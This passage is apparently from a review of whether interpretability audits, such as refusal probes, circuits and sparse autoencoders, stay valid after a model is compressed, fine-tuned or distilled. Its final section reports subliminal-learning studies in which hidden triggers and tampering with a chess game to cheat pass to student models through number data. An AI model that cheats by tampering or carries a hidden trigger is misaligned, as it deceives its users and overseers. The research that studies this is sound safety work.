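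Their answer to the problem of non-uniqueness is to stop comparing single circuits. Many different networks can run the same algorithm, and Sun and Toneva treat two algorithms as equivalent if the networks that can run one are the same as the networks that can run the other. Nobody can collect all these networks, so they sample some, in a test they call congruity. To compare models 1 and 2, a researcher does the following:

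1. Make variants of model 1 by changing parts that don't matter for the task. Since these parts play no role in the algorithm, every variant should still run it. Do the same for model 2.
2. Pick two variants of model 1 and one of model 2, and record their activations on the same inputs. Measure how far apart two networks are by how badly a linear map converts the activations of one into those of the other, in both directions.
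3. Score a point if the first variant of model 1 is at least as close to its sibling as to the variant of model 2. Then repeat the comparison with the two models' roles reversed, which can score another point.
4. Do this *n* times, add up the points to get *s*, and compute the congruity, 1 − |*s*/*n* − 1|.

With 100 rounds there are 200 comparisons. If the two models run different algorithms, a variant's sibling should nearly always be closer to it than a stranger is, so *s* is about 200, *s*/*n* is about 2, and the congruity is about 0. If they run the same algorithm, the sibling should be closer only about half the time, so *s* is about 100 and the congruity is about 1. If the sibling is closer in 150 comparisons, the congruity is 0.5.

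A linear map can undo a rotation, so the distance between the toy model and its quarter-turned copy would be zero. Their different coordinates wouldn't count as different mechanisms under this test.

Sun and Toneva first tried it on a task where they knew the right answers. The task was to determine whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates. One of the sorting algorithms puts the numbers in order and checks that odd and even numbers alternate. With three numbers, it turns [3, 1, 2] into 1, 2, 3, which passes, and [1, 2, 2] into 1, 2, 2, which fails because two even numbers are next to each other. Another algorithm replaces each number with a count of the smaller numbers in the list. It turns [3, 1, 2] into 2, 0, 1, which are all different, and [1, 2, 2] into 0, 1, 1, where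 the repeated 1 reveals a duplicate.

They built each algorithm into a network by hand and then trained 100 variants of it, using a method that preserves the algorithm. The variants had between two and six layers and differed greatly in width. All 600 networks were right more than 96 percent of the time, so one could tell almost nothing from their accuracy about which algorithm they used. Congruity, however, was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 within the group of sorting algorithms, and averaged only 0.01 between the sorting algorithms and the other two. The score seems to reflect how similar two algorithms are, not just whether they are identical.

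The second test used real language models with up to 2.9 billion parameters, from the Pythia family and the older GPT-2 family. The models had to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier work, including a study by Tigges and colleagues that tracked Pythia's circuits through training, had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. This suggests that researchers could study the 160-million-parameter Pythia model to learn how the 2.8-billion-parameter one does the task. Two of the cross-family pairs scored higher than the rest, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

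The hand-built networks are stronger evidence than the language models, because the test grouped their variants by algorithm even though those variants started from separate random weights and had many different layouts. For the language models, Sun and Toneva made variants by disturbing attention heads that the task doesn't need, so all ten variants of a model kept its weights. Those variants could resemble one another because they come from the same model. If S ran A's algorithm but had learned it separately, the test might score them as different. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in training data and design, which could explain some of the gap between the families.

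Sun and Toneva also prove how representations and algorithms constrain each other. They define the distance ε between two algorithms as the farthest anyone would have to go from a network running one of them to the nearest network running the other. If *d* is the distance between two models' activations, then

ε ≥ (*d* − slack) / (*L* + 1).

The slack allows for differences between the models' outputs and for error in the linear map from activations to outputs. *L* is large if small changes in a circuit can change the activations a lot. Very different activations are therefore evidence of different algorithms, unless *L* or the slack is large. Inferring similar algorithms from similar activations works only if networks that run the same algorithm don't vary much.

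How much they vary depends on how much detail counts as part of "the algorithm". Kim's structure types raised the same difficulty. In the congruity test, the researcher sets the level of detail in step 1 by deciding which changes leave the algorithm intact.

That step also limits how much work the test saves, because the company has to know which parts of S don't matter for refusing before it can make variants of S. Sun and Toneva stress that this is much easier than finding a complete circuit, since standard methods can score all the parts at once, but for the GPT-2 and Pythia experiment they relied on circuits that others had already mapped. The company would also need to know A's algorithm from the original audit, because high congruity shows only that S shares the algorithm, not what the algorithm is.

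### Safety claims about circuits

All these methods assume that researchers can say which parts of a model matter for a task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) asked whether circuits have two properties this requires. A circuit is consistent if mostly the same parts matter from one example of the task to the next, and specific if those parts matter more for this task than for others.

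They studied six tasks, including addition, logic puzzles and school science questions, in five models with up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10 percent. The circuit for the whole task consisted of the parts kept in at least half the examples. They did this with two search methods and two sizes of part. The larger parts were attention heads and MLP blocks (the blocks in each layer that process one token at a time), and the smaller parts were the individual neurons inside the MLP blocks.

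| | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a typical example's circuit that belongs to the task circuit | 78–89% | 4–5% |
| Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 1–5 points | 27–29 points |

Circuits made of components were consistent but hardly specific. Removing the circuit for one task usually hurt performance on another task about as much as on the original task. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 were MLP blocks, which probably do general work that any task needs. Circuits made of neurons were inconsistent, though they were specific to their tasks. In one model, Li and Subramani also tried circuits made of sparse autoencoder features, which behaved much like the neuron circuits.

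The search method also mattered. For the same task in the same model, the component circuits found by the two methods overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Circuits that one of the methods found for two *different* tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average.

A safety claim such as "A and F refuse using the same circuit" is therefore hard to evaluate without knowing what the circuit consists of. If it consists of components, the claim might be true only because A and F use those components for nearly everything, including arithmetic. The auditors would need to show that ablating the components harms refusal more than it harms other abilities. If the circuit consists of neurons, it may include few of the neurons that matter for a particular request, so even a perfect match between A and F on the auditors' test requests would be weak evidence about the next harmful request. The finding that A has "no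 circuit for deception" is ambiguous in the same way, because "circuit" could refer to components, neurons or features.

This problem is less likely to affect the presence finding, which concerns a direction. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to interventions on directions than to those that remove whole components. They also didn't test refusal, longer written answers or larger models.

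The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) examined what happens when a company bases such documentation on a circuit. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small on the task with John and Mary, using thousands of combinations of settings taken from published software. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers produce the behavior and how widely it is spread. The statements differed for 73 percent of pairs of settings. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the settings, located the behavior in the early layers, and the next most common, from 28 percent, located it in the late layers.

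Mahale argues against treating these circuits as different descriptions of a single mechanism, as Makou and colleagues might, because the circuits didn't tend to get the same examples right. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a third of the circuits had only ten connections and the smallest were right only about half the time. Nearly all the circuits that Makou and colleagues compared kept at least 80 percent of the model's accuracy. Mahale's largest circuits were right about 95 percent of the time, so for them the result means only that their few mistakes fell on different examples. Under either explanation, an official who receives two contradictory statements still has a problem.

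Mahale proposes that companies list all the settings a competent analyst could defend, run the search with each, and report how many produce the same statement. A regulator might require agreement from 80 percent of them, about twice the agreement found for GPT-2 small. A company claiming that F has A's refusal circuit could do the same for both models. If the statement about A changes with the settings, a match with F under one setting is weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

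## Fine-tuned and compressed versions of the audited model

C and F have the same layers as A and activation vectors of the same length, so an auditor can run A's probe on either model unchanged and count the probe's mistakes without first checking whether the model shares A's mechanism. Several researchers have run tests like this, so there is a good deal of evidence about which tools still work after compression and fine-tuning, but less about which claims still hold.

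### Frozen probes after twelve kinds of update

Duan ran the largest of these tests, on two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. The probes covered four tasks:

- Harmfulness: whether a prompt makes a harmful request.
- Personal data: whether a text contains someone's personal information.
- Refusal: whether a prompt is unsafe or only sounds unsafe. The prompts came from XSTest, a test set that contrasts questions such as how to kill a person with questions such as how to kill a Python process.
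- High stakes: whether the situation in a prompt is a high-stakes one. Duan generated these prompts from templates.

Duan collected up to 1,000 prompts for each task and kept 30 percent of them for testing. The probes read six layers, and Duan trained five versions of each probe on different samples of the prompts.

Duan then updated the models in twelve ways. Five were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA fine-tunes, which trained a model to follow general instructions, to refuse harmful requests, or to rewrite text without personal data. Another three were the same fine-tunes with LoRA's added matrices merged into the original weights. The twelfth was QLoRA, which quantizes a model to 4 bits and then fine-tunes it, in this case on safety data.

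Each combination of model, task, update, layer and probe version is a cell. The study would have had 2,880 cells, but three of the quantized versions of Gemma were not publicly available, which left 2,520. Duan decided in advance to count a fall in AUC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and an AUC below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
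| Quantization (five methods) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization rarely harmed a probe, while fine-tuning harmed about half of them. Nearly the same cells failed whether or not the LoRA matrices were merged, so the cause is the change to the weights, not how the company serves the model. QLoRA did the most damage, even though 4-bit quantization alone did very little.

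The frequency of large drops also varied by task, from 57 percent of cells for personal data to 36 percent for harmfulness, 21 percent for high stakes and 8 percent for refusal. These figures understate the risk from fine-tuning because they include the quantized models, which had only 16 large drops across all four tasks. At least 344 of the 360 large drops for personal data therefore followed fine-tuning, which is at least 82 percent of the 420 fine-tuned cells. For refusal, the rate after fine-tuning is at most 12 percent, even if every large drop is attributed to it.

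Duan suggests two reasons why the personal-data probes did badly. Two of the seven fine-tuning updates trained the models to handle personal data differently, which probably changed the activations these probes read. Personal data is also a narrow property, and a model may represent it along directions in which its activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily shifts those directions.

A small fall in AUC can matter a lot when a probe is used as an alarm. The harmfulness probes' AUC fell by a median of only 0.024, but at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the share of harmful prompts they caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points.

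The good result for refusal may not be reliable. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes a similar test, again with XSTest prompts and Qwen2.5-7B, but also with Qwen2.5-3B. After the models were fine-tuned on a few hundred examples of refusals, the AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.05 to 0.08 on the 7B model and by 0.08 to 0.10 on the 3B model. Quantization lowered it by less than 0.005 on the 7B model and by 0.02 to 0.04 on the 3B model, where most of the drop was in a single layer. A company that compresses a small model therefore has more reason to recheck its probes.

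### How a rotation breaks a probe

A quarter turn made the toy model's probe useless. A smaller rotation can also do harm, depending on what else varies in the activations.

Suppose the first number in an activation tracks harmfulness, and the second tracks the length of the prompt and varies much more. The probe raises an alarm when the first number is above zero. Fine-tuning then rotates every activation by about 37 degrees, which turns (*x*, *y*) into (0.8*x* − 0.6*y*, 0.6*x* + 0.8*y*).

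| Prompt | Before | After | Frozen probe's score | Score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, long | (1, 4) | (−1.6, 3.8) | −1.6 | 1 |
| Harmful, short | (1, −4) | (3.2, −2.6) | 3.2 | 1 |
| Harmless, long | (−1, 4) | (−3.2, 2.6) | −3.2 | −1 |
| Harmless, short | (−1, −4) | (1.6, −3.8) | 1.6 | −1 |

After the update, the frozen probe misses the long harmful prompt and wrongly flags the short harmless one. AUC is the share of harmful-harmless prompt pairs in which the harmful prompt scores higher. It fell from 1.0 (4 of 4 pairs) to 0.75 (3 of 4).

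To repair the probe, the company runs two other prompts through both versions of the model. Suppose the first has the activation (2, 0) in the old version and (1.6, 1.2) in the new one, and the second has (0, 5) in the old version and (−3, 4) in the new one. Only one linear map takes both new activations back to the old ones. It calculates the old first number as 0.8 times the new first number plus 0.6 times the new second number. For the long harmful prompt, that is 0.8 × (−1.6) + 0.6 × 3.8 = 1, as before the update. The other three scores also return to their old values, and the AUC returns to 1.0. The company doesn't need to know whether the two extra prompts are harmful. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so researchers need many more prompts and have to accept an approximate fit.

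If length had varied less, so that the second number was 0.5 or −0.5, the same rotation would have caused no errors. The harmful prompts would score 0.5 and 1.1, and the harmless ones −1.1 and −0.5. The damage therefore depends on how much length varies as well as on the angle.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for unsafe prompts on four base models, which have only learned to predict text. Tsatsos then applied the probes unchanged to chat models made from those base models. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 34 degrees, but the probes' AUC on XSTest changed by only −0.006 to +0.027.

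Tsatsos also works out how much damage to expect from a rotation by an angle θ if the two classes form equal, round clouds of points. The frozen probe then keeps a share cos θ of the separation between them, which gives

AUC after = Φ(cos θ × Φ⁻¹(AUC before)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A rotation of 30 degrees would lower an AUC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. The clouds in the table are far from round, because length varies four times as much as harmfulness, and that is why the probe there did so much worse. Duan's suggestion about personal data fits this picture, since a weak signal next to large irrelevant variation is the easiest to lose.

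### Retraining, predicting and repairing

Across 42 of the cells, retrained probes recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUC, so in most of these cells fine-tuning had moved the information rather than erased it.

Other kinds of training may degrade probes more. Duan did not test reinforcement learning, although developers commonly use it. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracks a probe while reinforcement learning trains a model on a coding task. The frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only about half of the loss.

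Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail on an updated model before testing any of them on it. The predictor used facts such as the task, the layer, the kind of update, the probe's original AUC and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations. In the hardest test, Duan fitted the predictor without one whole family of updates, such as QLoRA, and then used it to rank the omitted cells. The correlation with their actual ranking was 0.72, against 0.58 for the best simple method, which looks up the average drop in similar cells. When a model was left out instead, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller gap than the 0.05 Duan had set as the margin for success. The predictor can therefore help a company decide which probes to recheck first, but probes predicted to hold up still need to be checked.

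Duan tested the repair on a separate set of 216 cells. The probe didn't need repair in 105 of them. In the other 111, Duan fitted a map from the new activations to the old ones, as in the example above, and it repaired every probe without new labels. Shuffling the pairs, so that the map matched one prompt's new activation with another prompt's old one, made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on the correspondence between the two versions.

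Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or rose above 0.70, but the actual recoveries were much better than this lenient standard required. Personal-data probes started at 0.855, lost 0.13 to 0.15, and recovered to between 0.853 and 0.861. Harmfulness probes ended slightly above their original score.

The study is narrower than its 2,520 cells suggest. They cover only 84 combinations of model, task and update, each tested at six layers with five versions of the probe. Both models are small by current standards, all the fine-tuning used LoRA or QLoRA, and three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen. The sharp difference between quantization and fine-tuning is the most secure result because it appeared in both models. A claim that label-free repair always works would need evidence from more models and heavier training.

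### Sparse autoencoders keep working while their features change roles

A sparse autoencoder is a more general tool than a probe and costs far more to train, so reusing one saves more.

The first results were encouraging. In a 2024 experiment that Tsatsos describes, researchers trained an autoencoder on the base model Mistral-7B and used it to reconstruct one layer's activations in the chat model. When the reconstruction replaced the original activations, the chat model kept 98.85 percent of its ability to predict the next word, compared with 99.01 percent using an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. The method transferred less well to the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during chat training.

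Good reconstruction shows that the old dictionary can still describe the new activations, but not that each feature still appears in the same situations. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders from base models on the corresponding chat models, using six pairs. The autoencoders left 7 to 8 percent more of the variation unexplained when the chat models were processing conversations. About 5 of those points came from the change of text, and only 2 or 3 from the change of model.

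Galichin and colleagues looked at the roughly one in seven tokens for which the base and chat activations differed most. Of the features active in either model on such a token, only 10 to 50 percent were active in both. The dictionary still reconstructed these activations well, so Galichin and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features are active and seldom creates new ones. They call this feature drift.

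They tested what this means for refusal in Gemma-2-2B. For the base model and the chat model separately, they chose the 64 features that responded most strongly to harmful prompts compared with harmless ones. The two lists had only 5 features in common. They then combined each list into an approximate refusal direction and intervened on the chat model:

| | Direction from the chat model's features | Direction from the base model's features |
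|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to the true refusal direction | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| Share of safe answers to harmful prompts after ablating it | about 10% | about 70% |
| Share of harmless prompts refused after adding it | about 50% | under 5% |

An auditor with a list of the base model's "harm features" would therefore have had mostly the wrong list for the chat model, even though the dictionary transferred. Some of the difference may come from the prompt format, since the chat model received the prompts in its chat template and the base model, which has none, received plain text. Fine-tuning had also made a large change, turning a model that doesn't refuse into one that does.

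F is a closer match for the models in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) because they started from a finished chat model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra fine-tuned one copy for each of four tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving math problems, refusing harmful requests, and calling software tools. The raw activations barely seemed to change, and their average cosine similarity to the original activations stayed at 0.96 or above in every layer Chopra checked. But when Chopra passed the activations through the original model's autoencoder, the similarity of the resulting feature lists fell to as little as 0.56 in a late layer. For the copy trained to refuse harmful requests, it fell to 0.71.

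Both measurements can be right. Tsatsos points out that a few very large numbers dominate the cosine similarity of raw activations. For example, the lists (100, 3) and (100, −3) have a similarity of 0.998, although the second number has changed sign. A feature or probe that depends on the second number can fail despite the high similarity. An autoencoder also switches off any feature that falls below a threshold, so a small change in activations can greatly change which features are active. A high similarity between A's and F's activations is therefore not evidence that A's tools still work on F.

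Chopra also found changes in features that had nothing to do with the training. Of the 10 late-layer features that changed most after the sentence training, 4 concerned computer code, as did 5 of the 20 that changed most after the math training. These samples are too small for the exact shares to mean much, but they are a reason not to assume that customer-service training leaves everything else in F unchanged. Some fine-tuning may be more selective. In *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical reasoning mainly shifted a small subset of features.

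Compression again does less damage. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) studies pruning, which shrinks a model by setting some weights to zero. An autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 1B left 1.1 percent of that model's variation unexplained. It left 2.4 percent unexplained after a careful pruning method removed half the weights, but 7.7 percent after a cruder method that removes the smallest weights. The cruder method also cut the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. Whether the autoencoder still works after compression therefore depends on how the company compresses the model.

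### The same algorithm in different heads

The evidence so far concerns what researchers can read from a successor's activations, not whether the successor still computes its answers in the same way. The main early evidence on that second question comes from models partway through their original training.

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked circuits in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters through 300 billion tokens of training. One task was to complete the sentence about John and Mary. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group then copies the remaining name, "Mary", or lowers the probability of "John".

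The heads doing these jobs changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped after 30 billion. For another task, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, one head lost the ability late in training just as another gained it. The models kept doing the tasks throughout these changes. Tigges and colleagues also measured how much each step in the John and Mary circuit depended on the heads they had identified for it. This dependence stayed fairly high and steady, which suggests that the three-step algorithm stayed the same as the heads changed.

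In Kim's terms, a claim about the algorithm was projectible from one stage of training to the next, unlike a claim naming a particular head. But Tigges and colleagues studied simple tasks in a single family of models, and they didn't study fine-tuning. They warn that harder tasks may allow more algorithms.

Later work by Li and Subramani complicates their result. They followed the John and Mary task through the training of OLMo-2-1B, another open model. Their score for how much the model needed the circuit was 50 to 70 percent for most of the training, then fell to 9 to 13 percent after a short final stage on carefully selected text. The model may have learned other ways to do the task, so that removing the circuit no longer did much harm. For F, this drop matters more than the earlier stability, because fine-tuning is also short and uses selected data.

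Two studies suggest that fine-tuning mostly adapts a model's circuits rather than replacing them. Prakash and colleagues, cited by Tsatsos, studied how a model keeps track of which object has which property, and found that after fine-tuning the same components did the same job more strongly. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) compares circuits for mathematical tasks at successive points in fine-tuning. The connections between components changed two to three times as much as the components themselves, and the changes shrank as training went on. An auditor who finds A's components in F's circuit therefore still has to check how they work together.

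### Three ways to train the same model to refuse

In these studies, fine-tuning improved something the model could already do. Safety training can aim to change the very behavior that an audit examined. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, asked whether the method of training affects the mechanism. They took three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B, and trained each to refuse harmful requests in three ways:

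- by imitating example answers,
- by imitating answers that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe,
- by learning to prefer the better of two answers, with a method named ORPO.

In all three base models, the refusal directions from plain imitation and from ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. The components that mattered for refusal also differed by training method. In Llama, the largest effect after plain imitation came from a single attention head, which suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from an MLP block in a late layer, which promoted refusal. After ORPO, the effect was spread across many MLP blocks.

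Most of these models also behaved differently. On one set of attacks, the Llama trained by plain imitation gave harmful answers 34 percent of the time, and the one trained with ORPO did so 1 percent of the time. Since the models refuse such different requests, it is not surprising that they use different mechanisms.

Two versions of Qwen are a better example of multiple realization. On 2,000 disguised harmful requests, the version trained by plain imitation gave harmful answers 35 percent of the time and the version trained with reasoning 37 percent, a difference within the margin of error. But in the first, MLP blocks in the top layers promoted refusal, while in the second, one late MLP block strongly suppressed it. A company that tested only these requests would have thought the two versions refused in the same way. Another behavioral test would have shown a difference, since the first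 version refused 62 percent of harmless XSTest questions and the second only 24 percent.

The differences in mechanism are probably real, but some of the details may not be. When Nguyen and colleagues resampled their prompts, the ranking of components stayed fairly stable in Qwen (correlations of 0.79 to 0.90) but changed a good deal in the Gemma models trained by plain imitation and ORPO (0.45 and 0.39). As Makou and colleagues warn, two searches can find different components even in the same model. The ORPO models also had somewhat different training data from the others, because ORPO needs pairs of answers.

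These methods taught all nine models to refuse, starting from a base model that had received no safety training. A already refuses, so further training might adjust its existing mechanism rather than build a new one. Still, if the company retrains A's refusals with a new method, it has a specific reason to doubt that the auditors' presence finding still holds.

### What to keep for C and F

For C, the company can keep the probe on *r* after a quick check of its AUC and alarm threshold. The check matters more if A is small or the compression is crude. For F, the company should assume the probe is unreliable until a test shows otherwise, even if the fine-tuning was unrelated to safety. A fitted map will often repair the probe, but only if the company has kept A, or at least A's activations on a set of prompts. An autoencoder for A is probably usable on F too, but the company should recheck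 what the features in any safety finding now respond to.

The claim that one direction controls refusal probably holds for C, because compression aims to preserve the whole computation and the probes that read that computation keep working. The claim is more likely to hold for F after customer-service training than after new safety training. In either case, the auditors can check the claim by recomputing the direction in F from a few dozen prompts and ablating it. This takes far less work than the original audit because they already know what to look for.

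The ablation is still needed even if the old probe works, because a probe shows only that information is present, not how the model uses it. This limit also applies to Duan's refusal probes, which were the most stable of the four kinds, even after training on refusals.

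## Distilled models

C and F start as copies of A, but a distilled model can start from any weights. To make D, the company runs the same text through A (the teacher) and D (the student) and compares the probabilities they give to each possible next token. If A gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is" and D gives it 0.6, training adjusts D's weights to bring its probability closer to 0.9. In a version that takes less compute, D learns only from text that A has written. Neither version compares the two models' activations, so distillation is the most direct test of whether models with matching outputs also have matching mechanisms. The test is clean only if D's starting weights are unrelated to A's, which isn't true of the pair of models that researchers have studied most.

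### GPT-2 and its student

In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with DistilGPT2, its six-layer distilled version. They studied the circuits both models use to continue a series of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They measured how much higher each model scored the correct next number than the last one given. Then they ablated the attention heads and MLP blocks, kept those whose removal reduced this difference by at least 20 percent, and worked out what each one did.

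| Job | Head in GPT-2 | Loss when ablated | Head in DistilGPT2 | Loss when ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect repeated items | layer 1, head 5 | 28% | none | – |
| Detect the numbers | layer 4, head 4 | 33% | layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Move them to the last token | layer 7, head 11 | 42% | layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Find the next number | layer 9, head 1 | 35% | layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student also had one MLP block doing the work of two in GPT-2. The student had no counterpart to GPT-2's layer 8 MLP block, which had pushed GPT-2 slightly towards repeating the last number, so losing it was an improvement.

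Haskins and Adams attribute these changes to distillation, but some of them probably happened before it began. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) point out in *What Survives Distillation?* that DistilGPT2 started with every other layer of GPT-2. In the table, the student's three heads have the same numbers within their layers as the teacher's. That numbering is arbitrary, so if the student had built the heads from scratch, all three would match by chance only about once in 1,700 tries. More likely they are GPT-2's own heads, which the developers copied with their layers and then retrained. The two missing components come from layers 1 and 8, which may not have been among the layers copied.

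Faumi and Sumanathilaka studied two other tasks on which GPT-2 depends on heads in its late layers. In one, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and has to choose a number above 32. DistilGPT2 was right 87 percent of the time and GPT-2 94 percent, and head 1 of DistilGPT2's layer 4 attended to the text much as head 1 of GPT-2's layer 9 did. On the other task, the sentence about John and Mary, accuracy fell from 95 percent in GPT-2 to 35 percent in DistilGPT2, and no head in DistilGPT2 replaced those that copy the right name in GPT-2. Faumi and Sumanathilaka suggest that a circuit survives distillation if its steps fit into six layers, but two circuits are too few to test this.

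A behavioral test of the task would reveal that the circuit was lost, so the loss is less of a problem for an auditor than it might seem. In the case where the behavior survived, the mechanism seems to have survived too, but that student was initialized with parts of its teacher.

Tools transferred less well. The two models' activations are lists of the same length, so GPT-2's sparse autoencoders run on DistilGPT2 unchanged. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka compared layers at the same relative depth, a feature's activity in the two models had an average correlation of about 0.53 in the middle and last layers. The correlation was 0.09 when they compared the sixth layer of each model.

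### A score for alignment

Finding and matching circuits by hand takes a long time, so Haskins and Adams also propose an automatic score:

1. Ablate each component of both models and measure the harm to the task. Divide by the largest harm in that model, which gives each component an influence *I* between 0 and 1.
2. Match each teacher component to the student component of the same kind with the most similar activations, and call the similarity *S*.
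3. For each pair, compute *S* × (1 − |*I*_teacher − *I*_student|), and average the results.

If a teacher head with an influence of 0.8 is matched to a student head with an influence of 0.6 at a similarity of 0.9, the pair adds 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the total before averaging.

On the number task, the score was 0.98 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and its 4-billion-parameter student, 0.95 for GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2, and 0.89 for BERT and its student DistilBERT. BERT is an older model that reads text in both directions. The score was 0.77 for GPT-2 and DistilBERT, which are not teacher and student. The score also fell when Haskins and Adams added noise to the student's activations.

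But GPT-2 and DistilGPT2 scored 0.92 on the sentence about John and Mary, which DistilGPT2 can't complete. The score is probably high because it averages over all 156 of GPT-2's components, most of which do little for any one task. If 150 had no influence in either model and a similarity of 0.95, the score would be 0.91 even if the six components that mattered had a similarity of 0. A high score for A and D on refusal would therefore be weak evidence that D had kept A's refusal mechanism. To save computation, Haskins and Adams suggest matching only the most influential components, which would also reduce this problem.

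### Fewer components, each doing more

In all three pairs, removing a component harmed the student more than the teacher. The average loss on the number task was 3.1 percent for the teacher and 12.2 percent for the student in the GPT-2 pair, 6.3 and 16.9 percent in the BERT pair, and 0.8 and 2.2 percent in the Llama pair. The students' losses were therefore 2.6 to 4 times their teachers'. Each student has half as many layers as its teacher, so one would expect the loss only to double if the work were spread in the same way. Haskins and Adams think the students lack the backup heads that can take over in a larger model when another head fails.

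The paper infers that students will cope less well with unfamiliar inputs, but its experiments only removed components, and it relies on earlier research to connect the two. The result still matters to an auditor, because removing a head that A can do without might destroy D's ability to refuse. With fewer backups, D's refusal mechanism might also be easier for an auditor to find by ablation and for an attacker to disable.

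### Training on outputs barely aligns the internals

A student with its own weights is a better test. In *Circuit Distillation*, Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2025) trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the answers of one with 8 billion, in a task that involved tracking which object is in which box. They paired attention heads from the two models that were about equally important to the task, then measured how similarly each pair represented a set of inputs. Their score ignores rotations and equals 1 for a perfect match.

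When Wadhwa and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers, its accuracy rose from 68 percent to between 73 and 75 percent, but the similarity between its heads and the teacher's paired heads rose only from 0.37 to 0.41. The student could already do the task fairly well, so this training may have improved a mechanism it already had. When the researchers also rewarded similarity directly, similarity rose to 0.71 and accuracy to 77 percent.

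A company could use the same method to give D a refusal mechanism like A's. The company would need a map of A's refusal circuit, and D would already need some ability to refuse, because otherwise it would have no heads to pair with A's.

### Subliminal learning

Outputs can also carry more than they seem to. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from data that has nothing to do with the trait, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

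1. Instruct a model to love cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. This model is the teacher.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student questions such as what its favorite animal is.

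Nief and colleagues tested a preference for wolves. When the student had its default system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation), the share of answers that mentioned a wolf rose from 9 percent to as much as 50 percent. With another system prompt in both training and testing, the share reached 98 percent. Cloud and colleagues found that such preferences passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

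Their explanation was the shared starting point, and a toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why it could matter. Suppose the model answers number questions with *a* + *b*, its liking for cats is *b*, and both weights start at 0. Making the teacher like cats raises *b* to 1, which also changes its number answers from 0 to 1. When a student that also starts at zero is trained to match those answers, ordinary training raises both weights equally, to 0.5 each. The student therefore acquires half the teacher's liking for cats from numbers alone. A student that started at *a* = 2 and *b* = −1 would already give the right numbers, so training would not change its weights.

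In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced most of the effect in real models to a single direction. Instructing the teacher to love cats shifts its activations along this direction. When they removed the shift while the teacher was writing numbers, the student acquired almost none of the preference for cats. When they steered the teacher along the direction instead of instructing it, the student acquired the preference. Fine-tuning had given the student a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait. Their explanation for the failures to transfer between different models is that each model represents the same concept along a different direction.

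More worrying traits can also spread this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Students trained only on its number sequences answered in French for 23.5 percent of such prompts and never for other prompts. The researchers steered another teacher to cheat at chess by tampering with the game. Its students, also trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58 percent of games, compared with 11 percent for the original model.

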